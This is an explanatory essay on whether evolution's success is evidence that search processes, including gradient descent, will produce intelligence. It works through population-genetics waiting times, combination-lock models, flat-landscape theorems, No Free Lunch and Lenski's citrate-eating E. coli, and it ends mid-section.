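# Evolution as evidence that search will produce AI capabilities

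## The argument from evolution and the terms it needs

The argument from evolution holds that people should be able to build artificial intelligence because natural selection, which has no foresight, has already produced human intelligence. AI researchers have used it since at least the 1970s. Its older forms concern feasibility, claiming that engineers can probably match what an unguided process achieved. A newer form concerns how companies now make AI systems. They train a system by adjusting it repeatedly and keeping the adjustments that improve its results, rather than writing out its abilities by hand. Some people think this is similar enough to natural selection that training will usually produce intelligence too, along with other powerful capabilities that nobody designed.

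Both forms of the argument depend on what a search will reliably find. A search here is any process that tries variants of a design and keeps some based on how well they do. Natural selection is clearly a search, but whether AI training is one in quite the same sense is part of the dispute.

### Mutation, selection and the fitness landscape

Every organism carries a genome, a long string of DNA made up of four chemical letters, and passes a copy of it to its offspring. This is called inheritance. The copying is very accurate but not perfect, and a change introduced in copying is called a mutation. One letter may replace another, or a stretch may be lost or doubled. Mutations are random in the sense that they don't become more likely because the organism would benefit from them, though some kinds are more frequent than others. Most make no difference or do harm. Occasionally one helps, and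 its carriers leave more offspring on average than their neighbours do. The offspring inherit the mutation, so it becomes more common. This is called selection. Masley (2026), in *The unlearned lessons of evolution*, calls the principle "almost tautological", because it amounts to saying that better copiers become more numerous.

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the requirements for evolution by natural selection to three: traits vary, they are heritable, and they affect survival and reproduction. *The selfish machine*, an essay on whether AI systems might evolve into selfish ones, starts from this list. None of the requirements involves DNA, so the idea can also apply to computer programs.

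Biologists picture evolution on a fitness landscape, a map of every possible genome with similar genomes close together. The height of each point shows how well the organism does. Mutation scatters a population's offspring to nearby points, and selection favours those that land higher up. Real landscapes have vastly more dimensions than the two on this map. A genome of three billion letters, about the size of the human one, has nine billion neighbours one letter away, because each letter can change into any of three others.

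A search's progress depends on whether any neighbouring design is better than the current one. If a chain of slightly better designs leads to a good one, selection can follow it by keeping each partial success and building on it, which biologists call cumulative selection. A stepping stone is an intermediate design that does better, or at least survives, and puts the next improvement within a short step. Without stepping stones, selection may never reach a good design even if one exists.

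The map from genes to traits can itself change. The World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016) uses height as an example. If each of an animal's limbs varies in length independently, growing taller takes several mutations, and the lopsided animals in between may do worse than their parents. If one mutation lengthens all the limbs together, the same improvement takes only that mutation.

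### Weights and gradient descent

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Large networks have many billions of them. The weights start out random, so the network's output is worthless at first. Training then sets them, without anyone choosing their values by hand.

The usual method is gradient descent. The training program gives the network some examples, such as passages of text with the next word hidden, and measures how wrong its answers are. It then computes, for each weight separately, how much the error would rise or fall if that weight moved by a tiny amount. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. Every weight then shifts slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

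new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

The program repeats this very many times with new examples. On a landscape of errors, good designs lie in valleys rather than on peaks, but the search moves in the same local way, by small steps to slightly better designs.

The research behind the World Economic Forum article treats evolution and learning as closely related. Selection shifts the regulatory connections between genes in the direction that raises fitness, much as learning shifts a network's connections in the direction that raises reward. But mutations arise without regard to whether they help, and each is tested only when an organism lives with it. Gradient descent calculates the effect of every small change at once, without building the variants. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It, adds that selection works on a compact genome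 that must then grow a whole brain, whereas gradient descent sets every parameter of the AI directly.

Researchers can also evolve neural networks literally, although today's language models are not made that way. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* describes a project in which small agents controlled by neural networks live on a chessboard-like grid and change by mutation alone, with no stated objective and no learning signal.

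### The argument in steps

With these terms, the argument from evolution to trained AI runs as follows.

1. Any particular mutation that one could name in advance is very improbable.
2. At any given time, many different mutations would help.
3. Populations are large, so a great many organisms try out new mutations.
4. Selection keeps the mutations that help, and later ones build on them.
5. Intelligence helps an organism to survive and reproduce, so selection favours steps towards it.
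6. AI training also keeps the changes that work.
7. So training should usually arrive at intelligence, or at other powerful capabilities, however improbable each change along the way.

The first four steps are ordinary population genetics and can be tested quantitatively. Step 5 is less secure than it sounds. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), the most careful study of the argument, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom note that a better brain uses more energy and slows maturation, and that animals that die young have little time to benefit from learning. Step 6 is an analogy, and mutations and gradients differ in exactly the respect it compares.

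### How long a useful mutation takes

In a population with a million births per generation, a specific mutation that occurs in one birth in a billion appears on average once in a thousand generations. Adaptation takes longer, because most new mutations disappear, including helpful ones. The first carrier may die childless for reasons unrelated to its genes. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* calculates that a mildly helpful mutation has about a 37% chance of being lost in the first generation in the ordinary case. The risk recurs each generation until the carriers are numerous enough for their advantage to outweigh luck.

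A mutation reaches fixation when every member of the population carries it. For a single new mutation with a small advantage s, the probability of fixation is about 2s, which is known as Haldane's formula. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives a general form that divides 2s by the variance in the number of offspring, which is close to 1 in the standard model. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* simulated one mutant in a population of 250,000 until its descendants had taken over or died out, and repeated this 200,000 times for each value of s. The results matched 2s for small advantages but diverged from it for large ones, which was inevitable because a probability cannot exceed 1.

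An advantage of 1% means that carriers leave 101 offspring for every 100 that others leave. It gives the mutation a probability of fixation of 2 × 0.01 = 0.02, or one chance in fifty. So the expected number of successful mutations per generation is

1,000,000 × (1 / 1,000,000,000) × 0.02 = 0.00002

and the average wait is 1 / 0.00002, or 50,000 generations. In symbols it is 1/(2Nμs), where N is the number of births and μ the chance of the mutation per birth; the same expression appears in *Recurrent evolution of high virulence in isolated populations of a DNA virus*, as part of an explanation of how the virus could evolve the same trait several times over. For a species that breeds every 25 years, 50,000 generations come to 1.25 million years. For a bacterium that divides once a day they come to 137.

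If a thousand different mutations would serve equally well, the rate of useful mutations is a thousand times higher and the average wait falls to 50 generations. In the model in *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms*, the rate of beneficial mutation is the rate for one change multiplied by the number of useful changes available at that moment. Each mutation is as improbable as before, but there are more ways to succeed, so the improbability of any particular mutation is weak evidence against success.

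The 50 generations are the wait for a mutation that will go on to spread. At a 1% advantage in a population of this size, spreading takes roughly two thousand more generations, so dozens of successful mutations would be spreading at once, whereas the simple formula assumes that they come one at a time. A more serious condition is that each of the thousand changes must help on its own. If each change instead needs two specific mutations, each with a one-in-a-billion chance, and both must arise in the same birth, the total wait becomes 50 trillion generations. The wait is much shorter if the first mutation is harmless and can persist until the second joins it, but it is still far above 50,000 generations.

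Some real populations are so large that they hardly have to wait for a given mutation. *G. huxleyi*, a single-celled ocean alga, has at least 10^22 living cells and a mutation rate of about 5 × 10^-10 per letter. *How does evolution work in superabundant microbes?* calculates that if the cells divide once a week, every letter of the genome mutates somewhere in the population about 10^11 times a day. Karasov, Messer and Petrov (2010), in *Evidence that Adaptation in Drosophila Is Not Limited by Mutation*, studied a gene through which fruit flies become resistant to insecticide. They found that resistant variants had evolved quickly and repeatedly within individual populations, so waiting for the right mutation cannot have limited the flies' adaptation.

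In *Darwin's LLMs*, bturtel applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that although any single mutation may be rare, the population of AI copies is already huge, so a one-in-a-million variant needs to escape only once. This argument leaves out the chance that the variant dies out early, which cuts the rate by a factor of fifty in the worked example.

The calculation covers only one improvement, and it depends mainly on how many helpful changes are within reach. Intelligence took a very long series of such improvements, and nobody knows how many helpful changes were available at each step. A single step with none available could have stalled the process indefinitely.

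### Possible, abundant, reachable, rewarded

The claim that evolution shows what a search can find could mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the next.

The least ambitious claim is that the trait is possible, meaning that at least one design has it. Human brains show that intelligence is possible, provided that nothing outside nature helped make them. Masley argues that if evolution was unguided, then everything about how people think came together out of physical parts "one small step at a time, by a blind process", with nothing outside adding information or nudges. In support, Masley argues from physics that a non-physical mind that pushed on a neuron would make energy or momentum appear from nowhere. Anyone who accepts that evolution was unguided should accept that matter can be intelligent and that at least one path of small steps leads there. This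 leaves open how wide the path was and how often evolution would miss it.

Abundance is the share of all possible designs that have the trait, which is also the chance that a randomly chosen design has it. The abundance of intelligence among possible genomes must be tiny, since a random string of DNA does not make an organism.

Reachability is the probability that a particular search, from its starting point and with its budget of trials, finds a design with the trait. For a search that only draws at random, reachability is 1 − (1 − a)^n, where a is abundance and n is the number of draws. For a search that climbs, abundance does not determine reachability. Genomes that build an eye are a tiny fraction of all genomes, yet eyes have developed in many animal lineages, as Shulman and Bostrom mention. A climbing search can also get stuck on a minor peak when good designs are plentiful elsewhere.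 Whether a trait is reachable therefore depends on the search and where it starts, so a fact about natural selection does not automatically apply to gradient descent.

The most demanding claim is that the trait is reachable because the search rewards it. Some traits are by-products of what the search rewards. Human blood is red, for example, because selection favoured a molecule that carries oxygen and happens to be red. A trait can also be so abundant that a search would find it without any reward, which can be tested by comparing the search with one that ignores the score. Step 7 depends on the claim that the reward makes the trait reachable, because "training keeps what works" does not explain an ability that a trained network has only because most networks of its kind have it.

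### The published versions and their premises

Hans Moravec, then a young roboticist at Stanford, made an early version of the argument in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). He relied on the fact that intelligence had evolved more than once. Octopuses and their relatives evolved large brains separately from vertebrates, from a common ancestor with only a primitive nerve net, and birds do some of their cleverest learning with brain regions that mammals lack. One octopus, faced with a lobster in a corked fishbowl, eventually gripped the bowl and the cork and pulled. Moravec compared AI to flight before the aeroplane, when birds, bats and insects had already shown that heavy things could fly. Early aircraft lacked engine power, and he thought AI similarly lacked computing power, by a factor of about a million.

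Moravec also offered an explanation for how a search with finite resources could get so far. The effort needed to find the best assembly of parts grows exponentially with the number of parts. If the search first finds good small subassemblies and then combines them, the effort grows exponentially only with the size of each stage, and roughly in proportion to the number of stages. This is cumulative selection in engineering terms, and it requires subassemblies that are useful before the whole exists.

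The 1978 version of Moravec's companion essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), states the premise the argument depends on, that if nature has evolved a thing, then designing an equally good one is "not an impossibly difficult task". With this premise, Moravec moves from what is possible to what can be reached, and from evolution's search to the search by engineers.

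*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), preserved in the computer files of AI pioneer John McCarthy, includes the remark that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". This is true, but it doesn't refute Moravec's premise, because he needs only the reverse, that whatever can evolve can also be designed. A stronger objection in the comments is that there was no guarantee that the ideas then current in AI would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. Engineers could know that some search had once found a design and still have no method for finding it themselves.

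The philosopher David Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution did so, then people can produce AI before long (Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*). "Before long" means within centuries, and the conclusion holds only if no disaster, unwillingness or deliberate prevention intervenes. The argument depends mainly on the second premise. Chalmers supports it by noting that evolution had no forethought, so people, who have some, should in principle be much faster. He also lists possible objections to it. For example, evolution may have needed a history too complex ever to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck.

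Chalmers inserts the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" into both premises to meet such doubts. This makes the second premise easier to accept, but someone who thinks human intelligence was an extraordinary fluke will now reject the first premise instead, which hardly anyone would dispute in its original wording. Chalmers acknowledges this and claims only a prima facie case.

Shulman and Bostrom give two versions of the argument. Both start from the fact that evolution produced human intelligence and add a premise, numbered 2′, that producing it was therefore "non-hard" for evolution. They explain the term with two scenarios. In the non-hard scenario, a smooth path of improvements runs from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, many algorithms for intelligence are easy to find, and most planets with life end up with intelligent life. In the hard scenario, workable algorithms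 are rare, no smooth path exists, and only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces intelligent life. "Non-hard" therefore combines the claim that workable algorithms are abundant with the claim that evolution can easily reach them. A selection effect threatens premise 2′ in particular, because anyone who can ask how hard it was for intelligence to evolve must live where it already has.

The version of the argument based on problem difficulty adds premise 3′: if intelligence was non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers. Little more is needed to conclude that engineers will create it before too long. Premise 3′ needs support from something other than evolution, such as the record of human ingenuity, and Shulman and Bostrom find this awkward. With enough confidence in engineers, one could expect them to solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution,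 so the argument would no longer need evolution as evidence.

In the version of the argument based on evolutionary algorithms, engineers need no special insight. They run genetic algorithms, which mutate and select candidate designs. Premise 3″ is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the relevant work of natural selection on a human timescale. This version depends on how much computation evolution used and how much of it engineers can skip.

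Neither version was written with gradient descent in mind. The current argument keeps premise 2′ but replaces 3″ with the premise that gradient descent, starting from random weights and with the resources of a training run, reaches what natural selection reached from the first nervous systems. This premise concerns a different search on a different landscape, so evolution's record supports it only as far as the two searches are alike. Beyond that, the evidence has to come from the abilities of trained networks.

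## A combination lock: guessing at random and keeping partial successes

Richard Dawkins's book *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) contains a well-known illustration of cumulative selection, a computer program that bred strings of letters toward a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel". *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur 2026) replaces the breeding with a single combination lock, which someone spins once a second. The lock has 23 wheels, one for each letter of the line without its spaces. Each wheel carries the whole alphabet, and the lock opens only when the wheels spell out the line. This version is simple enough to solve with a few formulas.

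Arthur compares three ways of searching. In random search, every wheel turns on every spin, including those already correct. In ordered search, a wheel stops once it and all the wheels to its left are correct. In unordered search, any wheel stops once it shows its correct letter. Let L be the number of wheels, b the number of letters on each, and p the chance that a wheel lands on its correct letter in one spin, here 1/26.

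| Search | Expected number of spins | With 23 wheels of 26 letters | At one spin a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | b^L | 3.5 × 10^32 | about 10^25 years |
| Ordered | L/p − (L − 1) | 576 | about ten minutes |
| Unordered | about (ln L + 0.577)/p | about 96 | about a minute and a half |

The random figure is just the number of combinations. In the ordered search, the first wheel takes 26 spins on average. Each later wheel adds 25 rather than 26, because it may already have matched on the spin that fixed the wheel before it, so the total is 26 + 22 × 25 = 576. The unordered search keeps a match on any wheel. With d wheels still wrong, the next match takes about 1/(dp) spins, and adding these waits from d = 23 down to d = 1 gives the logarithm. Most early spins produce a match, but the last wheel takes 26 spins on average, more than a quarter of the total.

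Doubling the lock to 46 wheels squares the random figure, roughly doubles the ordered one, and adds 18 seconds to the unordered one.

The phrase is one of 3.5 × 10^32 combinations, so its abundance is about 3 × 10^-33 whichever of the three methods the person uses. Its reachability depends on the method. In an hour, or 3,600 spins, random search has about one chance in 10^29 of opening the lock, while the ordered and unordered searches are practically certain to open it.

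Extra searchers don't help random search much. They shorten the wait in proportion to their number, but each additional letter in the target multiplies the wait by 26. A billion random guesses are enough, on average, to find a target of about six letters. Arthur calculates that a billion people making a billion guesses each could expect to find a target of about twelve.

The search also has to keep its successes fairly reliably, so the person can only rarely spin a wheel that was already right. For the unordered search, Arthur puts the tolerable rate at 1/((b − 1)(L − 1)), or one chance in 550 per wheel per spin for this lock. Above that rate, the expected wait begins to grow exponentially with the number of wheels, because the person loses correct letters too often to have all of them right at once.

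Arthur uses the lock to argue that cumulative selection needs neither a population nor reproduction. A system only needs to vary, stay longer in some states than in others, and carry enough over from one state to the next. Random search doesn't meet the last condition. Arthur thinks gradient descent meets all three because each update makes a small change to the existing weights, but concedes that the gradient biases the variation. If Arthur is right, this supports step 6 of the argument from evolution, the claim that AI training also keeps the changes that work. However, a search can benefit from keeping partial successes only if the problem has them.

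### When a correct letter earns nothing

On Dawkins's lock every correct letter counts immediately, whatever the other wheels show. It is reasonable to doubt that nature is so generous. (Another common complaint, that evolution has no phrase in mind, matters less. Arthur's question is how long it would take to reach some complicated result from a humble start, and the lock needs a fixed phrase only to make the calculation possible.)

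Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, raises this doubt about a model by the physicist David MacKay, in which an organism's fitness is the number of good letters in its genome. A protein works only if it folds into the right shape, and its shape depends on the whole sequence. Many processes in a cell depend on a chain of enzymes, all of which have to work, and an eye or a brain needs its parts to fit together. Worden concludes that fitness is less like a sum than like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero.

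A search can still climb a product letter by letter as long as every factor is above zero, because improving any one factor improves the whole. The difficulty comes when the product is zero and stays there until several things are right together. MacKay assumed only that fitness is roughly linear "locally", which is plausible for small adjustments to an organism that already works, but much less so for a new protein built from nothing.

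Arthur's ordered search accounts for part of the problem. Turning HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time is easy if the intermediate strings can be anything. If each must be an English word, the route is less direct: HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL. The ordered formula covers the worst feasible case, in which only one route is open. It still assumes that a route exists and that each step changes a single letter.

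The time it takes to open the lock depends heavily on the size of the steps. Suppose the lock clicks only when a whole group of neighbouring wheels is right. A group of three wheels takes 26^3 spins on average, or about five hours. A group of six takes about ten years, and a group of twelve about three billion years. The groups all turn at the same time, so the whole lock takes at most a few times as long as its largest group.

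*Time scales of evolutionary trajectories w.r.t sequence length* (Pavlogiannis, 2014) generalizes this. A long sequence can evolve in a manageable time if it consists of short stretches that evolve independently, each stretch stays fixed once it is right, and the length of the stretches grows only with the logarithm of the full sequence's length. Moravec's point about building good subassemblies first relies on the same arithmetic.

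### Drifting across flat ground

Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, analysed searches in which selection gives no help until the population has almost reached the target. They modelled a population with a DNA sequence of L letters, each with four possible values. Mutations arise one at a time and either spread through the population or vanish. The target consists of one particular sequence and every sequence that differs from it in at most a fraction c of positions. Outside the target the fitness landscape is flat, so the population wanders at random. They call this landscape a broad peak.

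Such a peak can contain a very large number of sequences. With L = 100 and c = 0.1, about 10^18 of the 10^60 sequences of that length count as successes.

Chatterjee and colleagues asked how the expected time to reach the peak grows with the sequence length L. If the time grows polynomially, for example as L^2, doubling L multiplies it by a fixed factor, in this case four. If it grows exponentially, each added letter multiplies it by a fixed factor, so the time soon becomes impractically long as L increases.

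The supplement to the paper, *Detailed proofs for "The time scale of evolutionary innovation"*, contains the exact conditions. If c is at least 3/4, the expected number of mutational steps grows no faster than L^2. If c is below 3/4, then for long enough sequences the number is at least

(6 / (4c + 3))^((3 − 4c)L/16)

The base is greater than 1 whenever c is below 3/4, so this minimum grows exponentially with L. It is also a very loose minimum. For L = 1,000 and c = 1/2 it comes to only about 90,000 steps, whereas the figures that Chatterjee and colleagues extrapolated from calculations on short sequences are far larger:

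| Width of the peak, c | Expected steps, L = 100 | Expected steps, L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.0 × 10^18 | 5.9 × 10^170 |
| 1/2 | 7.4 × 10^7 | 1.3 × 10^65 |
| 3/4 | 183 | 2,666 |

They treat each step as a generation. An average bacterial gene has about 1,000 letters. Bacteria divide every 20 to 30 minutes, so they have had at most about 10^14 generations since life began.

The threshold of 3/4 comes from counting mutations. Suppose 750 letters of a 1,000-letter sequence differ from the centre of the target. Each wrong letter can mutate to the right one in one way, which gives 750 helpful mutations. Each of the 250 right letters can go wrong in three ways, which gives 750 harmful ones, so the population is as likely to move closer as to move away. A random sequence usually has about 750 wrong letters, since a random letter is wrong three times in four. With 600 letters wrong, there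 are 600 helpful mutations and 1,200 harmful ones. With 510 wrong, the odds are nearly three to one against a helpful mutation. To reach a peak of width 1/2, the population has to go from 750 wrong letters to 500. The odds get worse as it gets closer, and each further letter multiplies the expected time.

Dawkins's lock holds each wheel in place once it shows the correct letter, so correct letters are never lost. On a flat fitness landscape, where a partly correct sequence has no advantage, selection doesn't preserve correct letters, and later mutations can change them.

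At L = 1,000 and c = 1/2, about one sequence in 10^64 lies inside the peak, so finding one by drawing sequences at random would take about 10^64 draws. A drifting population takes about 10^65 steps, which is slightly worse. The population still reproduces and mutates, and selection would favour the target if the population ever reached it, but without a slope leading there, the target is hardly easier to reach than by random guessing.

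Adding a slope helps only if it extends far enough. Suppose that each letter closer to the centre multiplies fitness by r, in a population of N. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that the expected time is polynomial if

c × (1 + r^(N−1)/3) ≥ 1

and exponential otherwise. With an advantage of 1% per letter and a population of 100, the peak still has to be wider than about 0.53. With a population of 1,000, a width of one part in 7,000 is enough, because selection in a large population is much better at favouring small advantages over chance. But the condition assumes that the slope reaches out to at least three quarters of L, where a random sequence would start. If it reaches only halfway, a population of 1,000 with a 1,000-letter sequence again needs about 10^65 generations, nearly all of which it spends drifting to the foot of the slope.

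### More searchers, more targets and nearer starts

Chatterjee and colleagues proved that having many organisms search at once does not make success likely if the expected time for one search is exponential in L and the searches begin at least three quarters of L from the centre. Even if the number of searches grows as a fixed power of L, the chance that any succeeds within a polynomial number of steps is negligible. In their example, L = 1,000, c = 1/2, and 10^24 independent searches each run for 10^14 generations. The probability that any of them succeeds is below 10^-26.

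Having more targets is not much better if they are scattered at random. With m target centres, each surrounded by a slope or peak that extends to a fraction c below 3/4, the expected time is, with high probability, at least

exp(2 × (3/4 − c)^2 × L) / m

For L = 1,000 and c = 1/2, the numerator is about 2 × 10^54. A trillion trillion targets would reduce the minimum to 2 × 10^30 generations. The time is only divided by the number of targets, but it grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. As the first section showed, a thousand useful mutations shorten the wait a thousandfold, but this makes a practical difference only when the wait for a single one is already manageable.

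The one exception is when a function is so abundant that a large pool of random sequences will contain it. Biochemists have isolated a working catalyst from a pool of random RNA. Chatterjee and colleagues accept this for short sequences but doubt that it can be a general explanation for long ones.

Their own solution, which they call regeneration, is to restart the search repeatedly from near the target. It requires a process that keeps producing sequences only k mutations away. Gene duplication could do this, since it gives an organism a spare copy of a gene that can change while the original keeps working. Even without selection along the way, the chance that the next k mutations of a fresh copy lead to the target is at least (1/(4L))^k, where L is the sequence length. With L = 1,000 and k = 2, that is one in 16 million, so the probability that 16 billion restarts all fail is less than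 e^-1000.

To finish quickly, the search needs both a close starting point and restarts. Without restarts, a search that begins two letters away will usually move away from the target into the vast region where most sequences lie, so its expected time is still exponential. With restarts but a more distant start, at k = 10, the chance of success per attempt falls to about one in 10^36.

Proteins that switch genes on and off attach to short "words" in the DNA. Durrett and Schmidt, two mathematicians then at Cornell University, calculated how long it would take for a given eight-letter word to appear, in at least one individual, within a particular stretch of 1,000 letters of the human genome. The average wait is 375,000 years if the stretch usually contains a word with seven of the eight letters right, and 650 million years if it doesn't.

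In *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), the biologist Claus Wilke objects that the exponential times follow from assuming a flat landscape, and that other assumptions can give almost any time. On a perfectly smooth single peak, for instance, the time is logarithmic, as it is for the unordered lock. Wilke considers regeneration close to a tautology, because it amounts to the claim that evolution succeeds on landscapes where it can succeed. Regeneration also needs no special mechanism, since a population on a minor peak next to the target would steadily produce nearby sequences by ordinary mutation.

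Wilke is right that the theorems don't establish what real landscapes are like. That takes evidence such as experiments on bacteria and evolving computer programs, or the estimate Wilke cites that 18 human genes have arisen from non-coding DNA since the split from chimpanzees. But I think "tautology" understates the value of the mathematics, which rules out some tempting explanations. If a new function required a long search across a flat landscape, billions of years and a planet full of bacteria would not be enough to explain it. The regeneration model can also be tested. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest introducing k mutations that destroy the function of a gene for a known protein, then counting how many attempts evolution in the laboratory needs to restore it.

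### No free lunch

The lock and the flat landscape give opposite answers for searches that both work by mutation and selection, or something very like it. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that this dependence on the landscape is unavoidable. They considered a finite set of designs and every possible way of assigning scores to them. If all these landscapes get equal weight, every search performs equally well on average, as long as one counts only trials of new designs. In symbols, for any two searches A and B and any list of scores y that m trials might produce,

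Σ P(y | f, m, A) = Σ P(y | f, m, B)

where each sum runs over all landscapes f.

A small example shows why. If four designs each score either 0 or 1, there are sixteen possible landscapes. Once a search tries one design and it scores 1, eight landscapes remain. Each of the other designs, whether or not it resembles the successful one, scores 1 in four of those eight, so the first result doesn't help the search choose which design to try next.

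On Dawkins's lock, by contrast, the score is the number of correct letters. Keeping partial successes helps only because similar combinations have similar scores. If the scores were shuffled at random, a high score would no longer mean that the phrase was near, and keeping partial successes would lose its advantage. On a deceptive lock, whose score fell with every correct letter until the last one, a climbing search would move away from the phrase and do worse than random guessing. Such cases cancel out the gains that climbing makes on other locks.

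The intelligent-design advocate William Dembski used these theorems to argue that evolution cannot search any better than blind trial and error. Wilke replies that evolution faces only biological landscapes, which tend to be smooth enough to climb. This answers Dembski, because the theorems assume that all landscapes are weighted equally, and nobody has shown that this is true of the world. Nearly all conceivable landscapes are as disorderly as the shuffled lock. But an animal with one changed letter in its DNA is usually almost the same animal and does about equally well, so neighbouring scores are similar. According to a summary on a finance site, Finadium's *"No Free Lunch" algos*, Wolpert has likewise explained that the theorems matter because they help to analyse problems that are not uniformly distributed.

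The theorem doesn't support the opposite view either. Similar scores among neighbours make some climbing possible, but they don't guarantee a path to any particular trait. A landscape can be smooth in most places and still be flat where a search needs a slope. Success on one landscape also doesn't guarantee success on another, and on some simple problems gradient descent has almost no slope to follow. Wolpert and Macready's result would hold whether intelligence lay at the top of a long, gentle slope or required twelve simultaneous lucky changes.

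## Evolution rerun: citrate-eating bacteria and evolving programs

*Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories* quotes the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's prediction that any replay of the history of life would "lead evolution down a pathway radically different from the road actually taken". Nobody can run that replay, but researchers can start many identical populations of bacteria or computer programs, let them evolve under the same conditions, and count how many arrive at a given trait. The count is a direct estimate of how reachable the trait is. Researchers can then change the reward or the starting point and see how much the count changes.

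### One population in twelve

Richard Lenski, a biologist at Michigan State University, began the longest experiment of this kind in 1988. He started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestral strain. Every day the laboratory moves a hundredth of each culture into fresh broth, where the bacteria divide six or seven times until the glucose runs out. The laboratory freezes a sample every 500 generations so it can later revive the cells and let them evolve again.

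The broth also contains citrate, at about twelve times the concentration of the glucose. According to Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, the high concentration is an accident. A 1950 recipe included that much citrate because citrate made penicillin more lethal in a screening method, and later laboratories copied the recipe for other purposes. *E. coli* has a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but it normally switches that gene on only when there is no oxygen. The bacteria in Lenski's aerated flasks therefore had a large supply of food that they could not eat.

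After about 31,500 generations, a few cells in one population began to use citrate, though poorly. By 33,000 generations their descendants used it well, and the population grew several-fold. *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) traced the first step to a copying error that duplicated a stretch of DNA. This put a copy of the citrate gene next to a promoter (a piece of DNA that switches on the gene beside it) that works when oxygen is present. A later mutation switched on a second gene, which lets the cell recover a nutrient it gives up in exchange for citrate.

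None of the other eleven populations had evolved the trait after 60,000 generations, even though it would have opened up most of the food in the flask. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, report that no further cases have appeared since. One success in twelve is compatible with a true probability anywhere from 0.2% to 38%. Fitness, by contrast, rose by nearly the same amount in all twelve populations. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* puts the typical gain at about 70% over 50,000 generations, with any two populations usually only a few percent apart.

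### Replaying from the freezer

The long delay had two plausible explanations. The trait might need an extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or it might depend on earlier mutations that only this population had accumulated. Biologists call the second explanation historical contingency, which *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* defines as the dependence of adaptation on a population's history. The same paper warns that people also use "contingency" for any unlikely event, a looser sense that would cover both explanations.

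Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested the two explanations in a 2008 paper. They revived cells from different points in the successful population's past and let them evolve again. Cells from every period should acquire the trait equally often if it needed only a rare mutation, but cells from later periods should acquire it more often if it depended on earlier mutations.

Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, reports no citrate-using mutants among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, and none among another 9 trillion cells from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations. The first result alone implies, with 95% confidence, a rate below about one in 2.8 trillion cells under the test conditions. Clones from later generations produced the trait significantly more often, although still very rarely. Blount concluded that one or more earlier mutations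 had raised the rate from almost zero to a level high enough for the trait to evolve in a population.

Leon and colleagues investigated how the earlier mutations could have done this. They inserted an artificial copy of the first citrate mutation into the ancestor and into clones from many stages of the population's history. Each altered strain then competed against an otherwise identical strain without the mutation. Along the lineage that eventually succeeded, the effect on fitness changed direction twice:

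| Stage of the lineage | Effect of the first citrate mutation on fitness |
|---|---|
| Ancestor and early clones | +1.7% |
| About 10,000 to 20,000 generations | −5.4% |
| 25,000 to 27,000 generations | +0.4%, indistinguishable from zero |
| From 29,000 generations | +2.4% |

The mutation's advantage in the ancestor is close to the smallest that such a competition can detect. If it is real, the first step towards eating citrate was already slightly beneficial when the experiment began. But many other mutations improved growth on glucose by much more, and their carriers would have displaced any cell that had started to use citrate. Some of the lineage's later adaptations then made the mutation harmful. It reduced fitness in 11 of the 23 evolved clones tested from across the whole population's history, in five of them by more than 20%. By 29,000 generations, further mutations had restored the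 benefit. The gains still available from glucose had also shrunk, so an advantage of 2.4% was now enough for the mutation to survive.

Blount described the earlier mutations as raising the rate at which the trait arises. Leon and colleagues instead think that a weak ability to use citrate can arise at any time, and that the obstacle is keeping it until a second mutation makes it valuable. On their account, a search that kept every improvement closed off the route to a much larger one for around 10,000 generations, and reopened it only by chance.

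One of the enabling mutations is probably *gltA1*, which alters an enzyme of central metabolism. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* found it in every citrate-using strain and in earlier clones of the same lineage that could not use citrate. When researchers removed it from the earliest known citrate user, the first citrate mutation became highly harmful. *gltA1* improves growth on acetate, the bacteria's own waste product, and *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* also links the population's readiness for citrate to an early adaptation to acetate. Selection for growth on acetate therefore probably gave the bacteria a mutation that later helped them evolve citrate use.

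### The same trait in nine weeks

In 1982 the geneticist Barry Hall was trying to evolve *E. coli* that could live on an unusual sugar compound. After 14 days the bacteria were growing on the citrate in the medium instead. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich, three microbiologists at the University of Idaho, suspected that Lenski's bacteria had taken 15 years to evolve this trait only because of how the laboratory kept them. In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection* (2016), they set out to make the trait evolve quickly.

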